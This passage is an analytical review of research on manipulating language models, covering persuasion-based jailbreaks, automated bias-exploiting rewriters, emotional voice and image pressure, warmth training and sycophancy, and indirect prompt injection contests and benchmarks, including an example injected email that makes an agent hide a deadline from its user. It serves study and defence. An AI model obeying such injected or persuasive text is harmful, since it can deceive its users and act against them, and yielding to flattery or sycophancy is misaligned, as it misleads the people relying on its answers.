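The researchers chose the substances from federal lists of controlled drugs and chemicals. They ran a pilot on every candidate and picked one per category that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused. This made an effect easier to detect, since a change is hard to see when the rate is stuck at 0% or 100%. But the 16-point rise therefore applies to requests that the models already handled inconsistently. If persuasion always multiplied the odds by 1.93, it would raise a compliance rate of 50% to 66%, but a rate of 1% only to 1.9%.

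An earlier pilot with GPT-4o shows how much this choice can matter. It tested 49 combinations of principle and request. GPT-4o always complied with the control prompt in 12 combinations, and in 10 it never complied with either the control or the persuasive prompt. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. Averaged over all 49, the rise would be at most about 6 percentage points.

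### Why the figures do not rank the principles

Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of the most effective ways to manipulate a model, with commitment at the top and liking and reciprocity at the bottom, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the principle. The baselines also differ. Social proof started from 57% and could not have risen by more than 43 points, while liking started from 19%.

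*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) tested the same principles on older open models and found a different order of effectiveness. Scarcity, which added only 9 points in the PNAS study, was the most effective overall, closely followed by social proof. The order also varied by model. Authority came last for Llama 3 but near the top for Gemma and Phi-4, and unity came first for DeepSeek.

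The effect of social proof may depend on small details of the prompt. The researchers told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if told that a survey of people said it should, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. In the preliminary study, however, social proof prompts saying that 92% of other language models had complied, rather than 8%, increased compliance with the drug request from 1.0% to 17.5%.

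The seven principles also leave out techniques that work on people but not reliably on models. Jordan's main experiment tested door-in-the-face, in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then asks for less. In the original field experiment with people, published in 1975, the technique raised compliance from 16.7% to 50.0%. One explanation is that people feel they should return the concession, which is a form of reciprocity.

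Jordan had each model refuse an extreme version of a question and then asked the milder version. Compliance rose from 29.3% to 65.8% in Claude Opus 5, and three other Anthropic models also complied more. It fell from 24.7% to 1.7% in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 58.8% to 43.3% in GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the three models from the PNAS study, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied less, falling from 29.8% to 13.8%, and the other two did not change significantly. Jordan asked for opinions, not dangerous instructions, so the result does not contradict the PNAS study. It suggests that researchers have to test each human persuasion technique on each family of models, and should be cautious about calling persuadability a general property of language models.

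### Automated persuasion

Meincke and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand and changed as little as possible, but other researchers have built systems that search for the most effective persuasion. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Synergistic Cognitive Biases to Bypass Safety in LLMs*, trained a language model to rewrite harmful requests so that they exploit cognitive biases, systematic errors in human judgement such as excessive trust in authority. (This is a different team from the one behind CrossMPI.) Their system, CognitiveAttack, draws on 154 biases and can combine several in one request.

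On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, it succeeded 60.1% of the time on average across 30 models. The method of Zeng and colleagues succeeded 31.6% of the time, and unaltered requests 7.7%. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the highest score for harmfulness. Results ranged from 93.0% on Mistral 7B to 12.8% on OpenAI's o4-mini, with Claude 3 Haiku at 13.8%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

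The biases' contribution is harder to determine. Yang, Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the system for rewrites that got harmful answers and kept the original intent, so it may also have learned other effective ways of wording requests. The natural comparison would be a rewriter trained the same way without the biases. The hot-hand fallacy, the belief that a run of success will continue, appeared in 33.5% of the successful rewrites, more than any other bias, but this may only be because the system used it most often.

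A persuasive rewrite may also succeed because it asks for something milder. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable content, such as instructions or code, and reworded them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models then complied with 263 of them every time, without any persuasion. CognitiveAttack rewards rewrites that keep the original intent, which should limit this effect, but an automated score may not catch every softened request.

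*Self-Persuasion* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes Persu-Agent, a system that guides a model into producing its own justifications for answering a harmful request, after which the model is more likely to answer. It draws on a psychological theory that people are swayed less by a message than by their own thoughts about it. Persu-Agent succeeded 84% of the time on average across open and commercial models. This can't be compared directly with CognitiveAttack's 60.1%, because the tests differed. Like the commitment prompts, Persu-Agent relies on text the model wrote earlier in the conversation, so it is also unclear whether the model has been persuaded or is continuing a pattern.

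### Emotional tone in speech

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, tested whether a speaker's tone of voice can put pressure on models that process speech directly, as it can on people. They used a speech synthesiser to produce 520 harmful requests in a neutral voice and at three intensities each of anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness, keeping the speaker and the words the same. At least three people judged the emotion and intensity of each recording, and the researchers replaced any recording on which these listeners disagreed. The researchers then played the final 8,320 recordings to ten models.

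No single emotion drew the most unsafe answers from every model. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of requests in a neutral voice and 4.8% in a disgusted one, its highest rate. SALMONN 7B and SpeechGPT gave the most unsafe answers to the neutral voice, so emotion made them slightly safer. The rate of unsafe answers varied between voices by at most 5 percentage points in the six safer models and by up to 12.5 in the others.

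Feng and colleagues then took the emotion that had worked best on each model and compared intensities. They conclude that medium intensity is often the most dangerous. Their results support this for five of the ten models, and the differences are mostly small. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave unsafe answers to about 17 of the 520 requests with mild disgust, 32 with medium and 26 with strong. The clearest effect was in MiniCPM-o 2.6, where the unsafe rate rose from 3.7% with medium anger to 16.9% with strong anger.

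This sensitivity may be another case of mismatched generalisation, since an unusual voice takes the input further from what safety training covered. It does not look much like sympathy or fear, because its direction differs in each model. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Emotional wording and emotional pictures

*The Emotional Baby Is Truly Deadly* (Xun, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested emotional pressure on multimodal models that reason before answering. Each request paired a risky picture with text, and the emotion was in the text. One version gave a socially acceptable reason for asking. Two others kept that reason and added emotion, one in a childish, pleading style and the other in an irritable, accusing style. The emotional versions got more unsafe answers, and the irritable style worked best on the open models. In some cases a model identified the danger in the picture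 during its reasoning but still gave the harmful answer.

Pictures can also influence a model's social choices. In *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (2026), six models saw images of either kindness or selfishness before choosing whether to cooperate. Five of the six chose significantly differently depending on which images they saw. The effect was large in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral 12B, moderate in Gemini 2.0 Flash, and absent in Llama 3.2. However, some models changed their choices after seeing any picture at all.

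That last result matters for experiments with emotional pictures. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached an empty image to harmless and harmful requests and measured how readily open models refused. The image clearly changed the refusal threshold in 17 of 22 model settings, making models stricter in 10 and more lenient in 7. Photographs pushed each model in the same direction as a blank image. If a model complies more often with a picture of a crying child attached than with no picture, the cause may be the presence of an image rather than the child. Comparing two pictures, such as the kind and selfish ones, avoids this problem.

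*GradeTrap* (2026) reports that signs of authority inside images shifted the judgements of commercial models, even when the models had instructions to ignore such signs. The questions were synthetic, and no subject experts had checked them. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026), a coherent but false written story about a moving train made almost all the models abandon the visually obvious answer. In an example with a kite, where the visual evidence was simpler, most models relied on the picture, and only smaller models sometimes accepted the false claim when it was repeated.

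These experiments measured cooperation, grading and factual judgement. A direct test of whether emotional pictures can jailbreak a model would send it the same forbidden request with a distressing photograph, a neutral photograph or a blank image, and compare how often it refused.

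## Whether a more human-like model is easier to manipulate

If persuasion works on language models partly as it does on people, making a model more human-like might make it easier to manipulate. But a model can be human-like in several ways, and each would create a different weakness. It may imitate human behaviour because it learned from human writing, have a warm, personable manner, or infer what people want from context, as a human listener does. A model can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a curt coding agent may be excellent at guessing what its user wants.

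Meincke and colleagues think imitation is the most plausible reason persuasion works on models. Human writing is full of people who defer to experts, return favours and are lenient with their own group, and a model learns these responses along with the language. If imitation were the whole explanation, models trained on similar text should respond to pressure in similar ways. In the PNAS study they largely did, and overall compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. But door-in-the-face requests worked on some models in Jordan's experiment and backfired on others, so later training probably matters too.

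Much of a model's warmth also comes from that later training. Human raters score the model's answers and tend to reward those that seem polite and cooperative. If raters also prefer pleasant answers to correct ones, the model learns to avoid disagreement, which a manipulative user can exploit.

Inferring intent carries a different risk, because an attacker may only need to hint at an instruction. People leave a lot unsaid, so a useful assistant acts on requests that nobody has spelled out. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this when it solved NVIDIA's picture puzzle and deleted a file.

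### Five models trained to be warmer

The most direct experiment on warmth comes from the Oxford Internet Institute. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) first described it in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, for instance by agreeing with their mistakes.

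The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. To check that the training worked, they measured how much more likely each model's text was to follow words like "My friend said" than words like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new versions warmer.

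The original and warm versions then answered questions on four topics. The warm models' error rates were higher by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. The researchers also added remarks to the questions, such as a statement that the user felt sad or believed a wrong answer.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in points |
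|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warm models were about 40% more likely than the original models to affirm a false belief. The abstract reports that errors increased by 10 to 30 percentage points. That range is higher than the average increases for plain questions, and presumably describes particular models in the harder conditions.

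Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to see whether something other than warmth had caused the errors:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.
- Three of the models, retrained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, ranged from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13 points fewer.
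- A system prompt asking for warmth also increased errors, though less and not as consistently.

The experiment measured reliability and agreement, not prompt injection. Its closest test to a jailbreak was a set of openly harmful requests, which the warm and original models refused at similar rates. The researchers deliberately kept refusals in the training data, which may have helped keep the rates similar. The results therefore suggest that a warm model is more likely to agree with a sad user's false claim, such as that the Earth is flat, but they don't suggest that it is more likely to fulfill the user's harmful request, such as explaining how to make a drug.

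### Whether warmth caused the errors

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026), Shi, Mehreen and colleagues challenged the Oxford result, arguing that the original experiment lacked a necessary control, a model trained on the same kind of conversations with the tone unchanged. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as the original, and trained three small models on both versions.

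| Model | Measure | Original | Retrained, tone unchanged | Retrained, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct on misconceptions | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| | Safe responses | 81% | 84% | 79% |
| Qwen3 8B | Correct on misconceptions | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| | Safe responses | 93% | 87% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Correct on misconceptions | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| | Safe responses | 90% | 89% | 86% |

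Training that left the tone unchanged hurt performance as much as warm training did, and sometimes more. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the long, chatty training conversations and the short factual tests. When they trained on examples closer to the tests, most of the losses shrank, even with warm answers.

This is a serious objection, because the cold style used by Ibrahim and colleagues is not a neutral control. Concise, direct answers might improve accuracy and so make warmth look worse by comparison. But the new study's small models, trained on ten times as many conversations, may have suffered general damage that hides any effect of warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the cold style on their three largest models, so the obvious next step is to train those models with the tone unchanged.

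The new study also doesn't settle whether warmth makes a model more agreeable. On its main sycophancy test, the original models resisted the user's view only 3.7% to 6.4% of the time, which left little room for them to become more sycophantic. Shi and colleagues also added emotional remarks to questions and found slightly less sycophancy, which conflicts with the Oxford finding about sadness. But happy remarks produced the lowest or joint lowest rate of safe responses in all six models tested.

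A model can also be warm without being especially agreeable. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns of conversation, tried a system prompt that told models to be proportionately warm but hold their position under pressure. Sycophancy fell from 27.4% to 8.2% in GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 24.9% in Gemini 3.8 Flash, and by roughly half or more in two other models. The prompt's developers tuned it by hand on the same test, so these figures are optimistic. A more neutral prompt reduced sycophancy by a further 5 to 18 points, but it also made models more likely to fail to acknowledge the user's feelings.

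### The claim that models will not break character

*Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems* (Liu and Lin, 2025) claims that human-like behaviour directly undermines refusals. It argues that training rewards a model for behaving like a consistent human character. If an attacker creates a situation in which that character would give in, the model has to either break character or break its safety rules, and it tends to break the rules. The paper calls this a "psychological jailbreak" and reports an average success rate of 88.1% on five models, using 100 harmful requests.

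The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2025 or earlier. The paper reports an average of 88.1%, but its figures for the individual models average 89.9%. More importantly, the persuasion method of Zeng and colleagues, which does not adapt to a model's character, reportedly averaged 87.4% on the same models, though its individual figures average 85.7%. The new attack's advantage is therefore 0.7 points using the reported averages, or 4.2 points using the recalculated ones. With so small an advantage, a drive to stay in character can explain little of the attack's success.

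Liu and Lin provide better evidence from tests in which they gave the models personalities. Their attack succeeded against GPT-4o mini 95.4% of the time with an agreeable personality, 89.5% with no assigned personality and 85.1% with a scheming, disagreeable one. Against Gemini 2 Flash, the rates were 88.7%, 77.7% and 72.4%. But the same pattern appeared with AutoDAN, an automated search for effective wording that does not target personality, which succeeded against GPT-4o mini 42.6% of the time with the agreeable personality and 35.2% with the scheming one. Agreeable instructions may just make a model less likely to refuse, whatever the attack.

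Liu and Lin acknowledge that human personality tests are only a rough tool for describing models. They could not tell whether an attack on a commercial model had changed the model's behaviour or only bypassed a separate filter. They used a model based on GPT-4 to judge the results.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for the idea that a model's character affects how easy it is to manipulate. The researchers trained models to have evil, sycophantic or hallucinating characters and wrote requests to match each one. In their example, the ordinary model refused a malicious question asked directly, while the model with the evil character answered a version worded to suit that character. The example changes both the model and the wording, so it doesn't separate their effects, and an evil character is very different from a friendly one.

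### Changing the personality and keeping the attack

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They prepared jailbreaks against seven open models with no system prompt, then sent the same jailbreaks to each model with a system prompt describing one of five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism.

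Personality made a large difference, but no trait was consistently safer or more dangerous. In the main results for one attack, an agreeable personality raised the success rate in two models, lowered it in three and left two unchanged. The rate fell from 90% to 52% in Llama 3.1 8B and rose from 2% to 10% in Llama 2 7B. Conscientiousness caused the largest increase, from 2% to 58% in Llama 2 7B. Each rate is based on 50 requests, so one request changes it by 2 percentage points.

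The wording of the personality description also mattered. With no personality, Llama 2 13B fell for the attack 14% of the time. The original description of agreeableness lowered this to 6%, but ten paraphrases of the same description averaged 18.4%. Ordinary job descriptions had large effects too. Telling the model to act as a philosophy tutor raised the rate by 50 percentage points, and telling it to act as a performance engineer lowered it by 10.

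In Llama 2 13B, the personalities that made the attack more successful also moved the model's internal representations in a direction associated with failing to refuse. That does not prove the shift caused the failures, but it suggests that almost any added context can move a model towards or away from refusing, as a blank image did in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Without a jailbreak, every model refused every harmful request, whatever personality it was given.

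Agreeableness has a more consistent effect on whether a model agrees with opinions. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 275 personas to 13 open models and had users state opinions and ask for agreement. In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas agreed more often. The relationship was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.87, and reversed in GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model tested. But models usually agreed less with a persona than as a generic assistant. Llama 3.1 8B agreed 36% of the time without a persona and 5% on average with one.

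### Warm training and harmful requests

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, come closest to connecting the Oxford experiment with jailbreaks. They trained four small models on conversations rewritten by the method of Ibrahim and colleagues, then tested them on 300 requests for harmful content and on 265 harmful prompts that included attacks based on persuasion and role-play. Warm training made harmful answers more common in two of the four models on the first test and in only one on the second. The abstract's statement that warmth training weakens safety is stronger than these results support.

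Some other empathetic training data weakened refusals much more. After training on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about feelings, Qwen2.5 7B answered 75% of the 300 requests, up from 40%, and Mistral 7B answered 88%, up from 60%. Empathy may not be the cause, because earlier research found that training on harmless data can weaken refusals by itself, and Cheung and Yang did not test an equally large set of unemotional conversations for comparison.

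They then rewrote the users' side of the conversations to be more sceptical and confrontational, and the assistant's side to be warm but calming. In all four cases, models trained on these conversations gave fewer harmful answers than the originals on both tests and were still warmer. A model can apparently learn to be friendly and still resist pressure if its training conversations include users who push back.

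Cheung and Yang also estimated the internal directions that correspond to warmth and to complying with harmful requests. If the cosine of the angle between them is c, moving the model one unit towards warmth moves it c units towards compliance. Before warm training, c was at most 0.074 in three of the four models, so becoming warmer would hardly affect their compliance. It was 0.846 in the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, which already answered 94% of the harmful requests. Warm training lowered c in all four models, which doesn't fit well with the researchers' suggestion that ordinary warm conversations tie warmth and compliance together.

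The scoring was crude because a program counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as harmful, so a kindly worded refusal could count as a successful attack. This could exaggerate the danger of warm models, but it makes the calming style's good results more convincing.

### Explanations that have nothing to do with manner

Many successful attacks do not depend on the model having a human-like manner. CLIP cannot hold a conversation, yet it misclassified an apple because of a note attached to it. A computed perturbation can make a vision encoder misread an image before the language model generates any text, and nothing suggests that giving the assistant a colder manner would make its reading of the image more accurate.

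The position of an injected instruction can also greatly affect whether it works. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) tested an agent based on GPT-4o with the same type of injected text in different places. Choosing the place well instead of at random raised the success rate from 25.6% to 34.7% in one set of tests and from 38.8% to 77.1% in another. With one fixed injection, agents based on GPT-5.6 and Claude models were nearly immune, while those based on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more susceptible. All of these models learned from human text and can converse pleasantly, so those properties cannot explain the difference. An attacker who adapted the injection to each agent might succeed more often.

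Social wording may still help an attacker. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) built prompt injections from persuasion principles and found that tailoring them slightly made them 5.6 times as successful in one environment and 2.5 times as successful in another. The sample was small, and the study varied the attack, not the model's warmth.

Some human-like abilities also protect a model. Meincke and colleagues tested reasoning models that were harder to persuade than GPT-4o mini and sometimes named the persuasion tactic in their reasoning. When praised, one wrote that the user was "trying to butter me up". People who notice flattery often become harder to flatter, and the same seems true of these models.

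Understanding intent helps in other cases. When GPT-4o-Audio answered a child's question about a power drill as if an adult had asked, a model that listened more like a person would have been safer. Claude Code's refusal in the Ghostcommit test also depended on understanding what the instructions would do. But Claude Sonnet followed those instructions in other tools, so this ability does not guarantee that a model will refuse. The outcome seems to depend on whether the model takes into account who wants the action as well as what the action is.

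### An experiment that would decide it

None of these studies both varied a model's warmth and measured prompt injection. A good experiment would train three versions of one model on the same conversations, with replies that were warm, unchanged in tone, or warm but firm. Each version would run in the same agent software and read a stranger's instruction in the same place. Half the instructions would be plain, and half would add a social appeal, such as a plea for help. Researchers would measure whether the agent carried out the instructed action, because a warm model might sound sympathetic while refusing.

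The key number is how much more warmth helps the social appeal than the plain instruction:

D = (W_social − N_social) − (W_plain − N_plain)

W is the attack success rate for the warm model, and N is the rate for the model with its tone unchanged. D is W − N for the social appeal minus W − N for the plain instruction. Suppose the plain instruction works 25% of the time on both models, and the social appeal works 40% of the time on the warm model and 30% on the other. D is 10 points, which would be evidence that warmth creates a social weakness. If warmth raised the success rate by 10 points for both attacks, D would be zero, and a general loss of resistance would be the better explanation.

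With success rates near 30%, a study would need about 660 independent scenarios for each combination of model and wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a D of 10 points. With only 50 scenarios per combination, the standard error would be about 13 points, which is larger than D itself. Using the same scenarios for every version would reduce the number needed.

The researchers should test jailbreaks separately from indirect injections, because warmth could have opposite effects on the two. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so a model that is eager to please the user is eager to please the attacker. In an indirect injection, the same eagerness might make the model more suspicious of a stranger's instruction, or the model might treat the stranger's email as kindly as it treats the user.

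The same scenarios could test whether inferring intent protects a model. After each attempt, the researchers could ask a fresh copy of the model who wrote the instruction and what following it would do. If attacks succeeded less often in scenarios where the copy answered correctly, that would suggest understanding helps. If they succeeded just as often, the model would need training to act on what it already understands. The effect of imitation would be harder to test, because that would require a comparably capable model that had not learned from human writing.

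## Attack contests and developers' own red teaming

An experiment tests only the attacks its designers chose. In an attack contest, hundreds of people try whatever they think will work, and the organisers count how often it does. AI developers also do red teaming, which means attacking their own models before release or having outside specialists do it. Contests and red teaming come closer than experiments to showing what a determined attacker can achieve, but their results depend heavily on how much the attackers know and what counts as success.

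### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The security company Gray Swan ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

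The contest had 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used tools such as email or a shop's database, in 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and let the participant write part of one item the agent would read. In one scenario, the user asks which emails are urgent, and the participant tries to write a marketing email that makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

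To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent both take the harmful action and show the user no sign of the attack in its final reply. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a judge model scored the reply.

This second condition makes the reported success rates lower than the rates at which agents took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, 8.5%. It took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply hid the attack in about 53% of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5%. Its reply hid the attack in only about 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts. Noticing an attack helps the user, but by then the agent may already have done harm, such as sending money.

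Participants could read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and the researchers counted every unsubmitted attempt as a failure. Counting only the 67,634 submitted attempts would raise the overall success rate from 3.2% to 12.8%.

Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, although it withstood about 199 of every 200 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37. The researchers excluded four other scenarios from an opening round. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, and most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, so uneven effort is unlikely to explain the differences between models.

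### How permissive the contest was

Participants knew far more than a real attacker usually would, since they could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Someone who emails a stranger rarely knows whether an assistant will read the message, let alone what the user has asked it to do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn.

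That is reasonable as far as the attackers' knowledge goes, but it does not cover their skill. A few participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and a more skilled group could have done better. Successes also rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. Most of the models ran with reasoning turned off, which may have made them easier to attack. When the researchers later reran successful attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked without reasoning and 30% with it.

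No single approach stood out. Imitating the model's own reasoning worked most often, in 4.3% of attempts. Telling the agent to suspend its checks worked 4.1% of the time, and promising rewards or threatening penalties worked 4.0% of the time. Such promises and threats are a crude form of the social pressure studied in the persuasion experiments, and their success rate was less than one percentage point above that of the average attempt. These categories overlap because a typical attempt combined about four approaches.

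Successful wording could be reused, though. One template, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues also tried each of 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attackers often struggle to make computed perturbations transfer at all, but wording that fools a well-defended model is likely to fool most others.

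### Whether more capable models are safer

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack (correlation −0.31), but the p-value was 0.3, so a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time even if capability made no difference.

Thirteen models are too few to settle the question. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between −0.74 and 0.29, so the results fit a strong protective effect, no effect or a slightly harmful one. Within the Claude family, the attack success rate fell from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, and attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8%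 against Kimi K2. Kimi K2 cannot read images, so it was not tested on the screen-based scenarios, where Gemini did worst. Even without those scenarios, Gemini would have had the highest attack success rate in the contest.

The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. If so, developers have to train models against prompt injection, because they can't count on improvements in other areas to solve it.

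### From a contest to a benchmark

Gray Swan also collects successful attacks into benchmarks, so that developers can test new models without running a new contest. Attack success rates are higher on such a benchmark than in the original contest, because it leaves out the attacks that failed. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.5% in the Arena but 2.5% on the 2,679 successful attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a rate of 4.7% after one attempt on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

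A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes a newer version of the benchmark. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they had worked on many models. Gray Swan ran the Claude models with reasoning turned on and without safeguards designed specifically for prompt injection. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

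| Model | After 1 attempt | After 10 attempts | After 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

Only five attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.16%. The lead over Fable 5 is too large to be due to chance. A further improvement of the same size would be hard to measure with this benchmark because so few attacks still succeed.

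### What repeated attempts add

Repeated attempts usually achieve less than the formula for independent attempts predicts, and Fable 5 is an example. At 0.6% per attempt, the formula puts the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at

1 − (1 − 0.006)¹⁵ ≈ 8.6%

Anthropic reports 6.5%. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because even a rate of 0.55%, the lowest that rounds to 0.6%, would give 7.9%.

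Differences in difficulty between scenarios can explain it. Suppose that in one scenario out of eight each attempt has a 4.8% chance of success, and that attacks on the other seven never succeed. The average chance per attempt is then 4.8% / 8 = 0.6%, as before. Over several attempts, the average becomes

- after 10 attempts: ⅛ × (1 − 0.952¹⁰) ≈ 4.9%
- after 15 attempts: ⅛ × (1 − 0.952¹⁵) ≈ 6.5%

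Both match the reported figures. Other mixtures of easy and hard scenarios would fit about as well, so the match does not show that exactly one scenario in eight is vulnerable. But the simple formula can greatly overestimate the attack's success over longer runs. After 100 attempts, it predicts 45%, while the mixture levels off at just over 12% because repetition doesn't help in scenarios where the attack never works.

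Real data for Claude Opus 4.5 show the same flattening. The formula predicts that its attack success rate of 4.7% after one attempt would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but The Decoder reports 33.6% and 63%.

Anthropic also reports separate success rates for the runs that Fable 5 answered itself (1.43%) and those that an older model answered for it (1.13%). Both are about twice the 0.6% in the table, so the two calculations must weight the runs differently. If the true average per attempt were about 1.25%, the formula would give 17% after 15 attempts, and the gap between prediction and result would be even wider.

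### What the screen-based results say about images

After 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 had succeeded in 4.1% of cases in screen-based computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. An agent that operates a screen reads it from screenshots, so an attacker's words reach the model as an image, whereas in the coding and tool-use tests they arrive as text. This difference may explain the higher success rate in computer use, but these figures alone don't establish that.

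The numbers are too small to support that. Since the coding rate is above zero, at least one of the five successes must have been in coding, so at most four were in computer use. The scenarios also differ in what the agent does and how it is attacked, not just in the form of the input. A coding agent reads files and runs commands, while a screen-based agent might click through a booking system.

The order differs in other tests. In the Arena, attacks across all models succeeded 4.8% of the time in tool use, 3.1% in computer use and 2.5% in coding, although attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (1.1%) succeeded most often in computer use. When Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with an attack program called Shade, only two of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) succeeded in computer use, compared with 9.26% in coding. Computer use therefore looks like the model's strongest setting in this test,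 although another test made it look like the weakest.

These tests also provide little evidence about the attacks on images described in earlier sections. In the Arena's screen-based scenarios, participants put text in places such as advertisements and sidebars. They did not hide faint lettering in photographs, exploit the way a system shrinks pictures, or compute perturbations. A model that resists nearly every instruction in a web advertisement could still misread a photograph whose pixels someone had altered.

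The results show that text on a screen can still redirect a recent model, though rarely. Testers could find out whether the image itself makes a difference by showing an agent the same web page with the same injected sentence, once as a screenshot and once as extracted text. Anthropic's browser test comes close to this comparison, since its attacks reach the model through either screenshots or page text, but Anthropic reports only one combined rate.

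### A stronger attacker on coding tasks

The attacks in a benchmark are fixed, so a model can score well just by resisting familiar attacks. Shade is meant to avoid this problem by using search and reinforcement learning, with some human help, to improve its attacks. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer models, with 200 attempts per scenario.

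Gray Swan has since built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then how many of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. All the models ran with reasoning turned on. The last column shows results with added detection probes, which check what the agent reads for injected instructions before it acts.

| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
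|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

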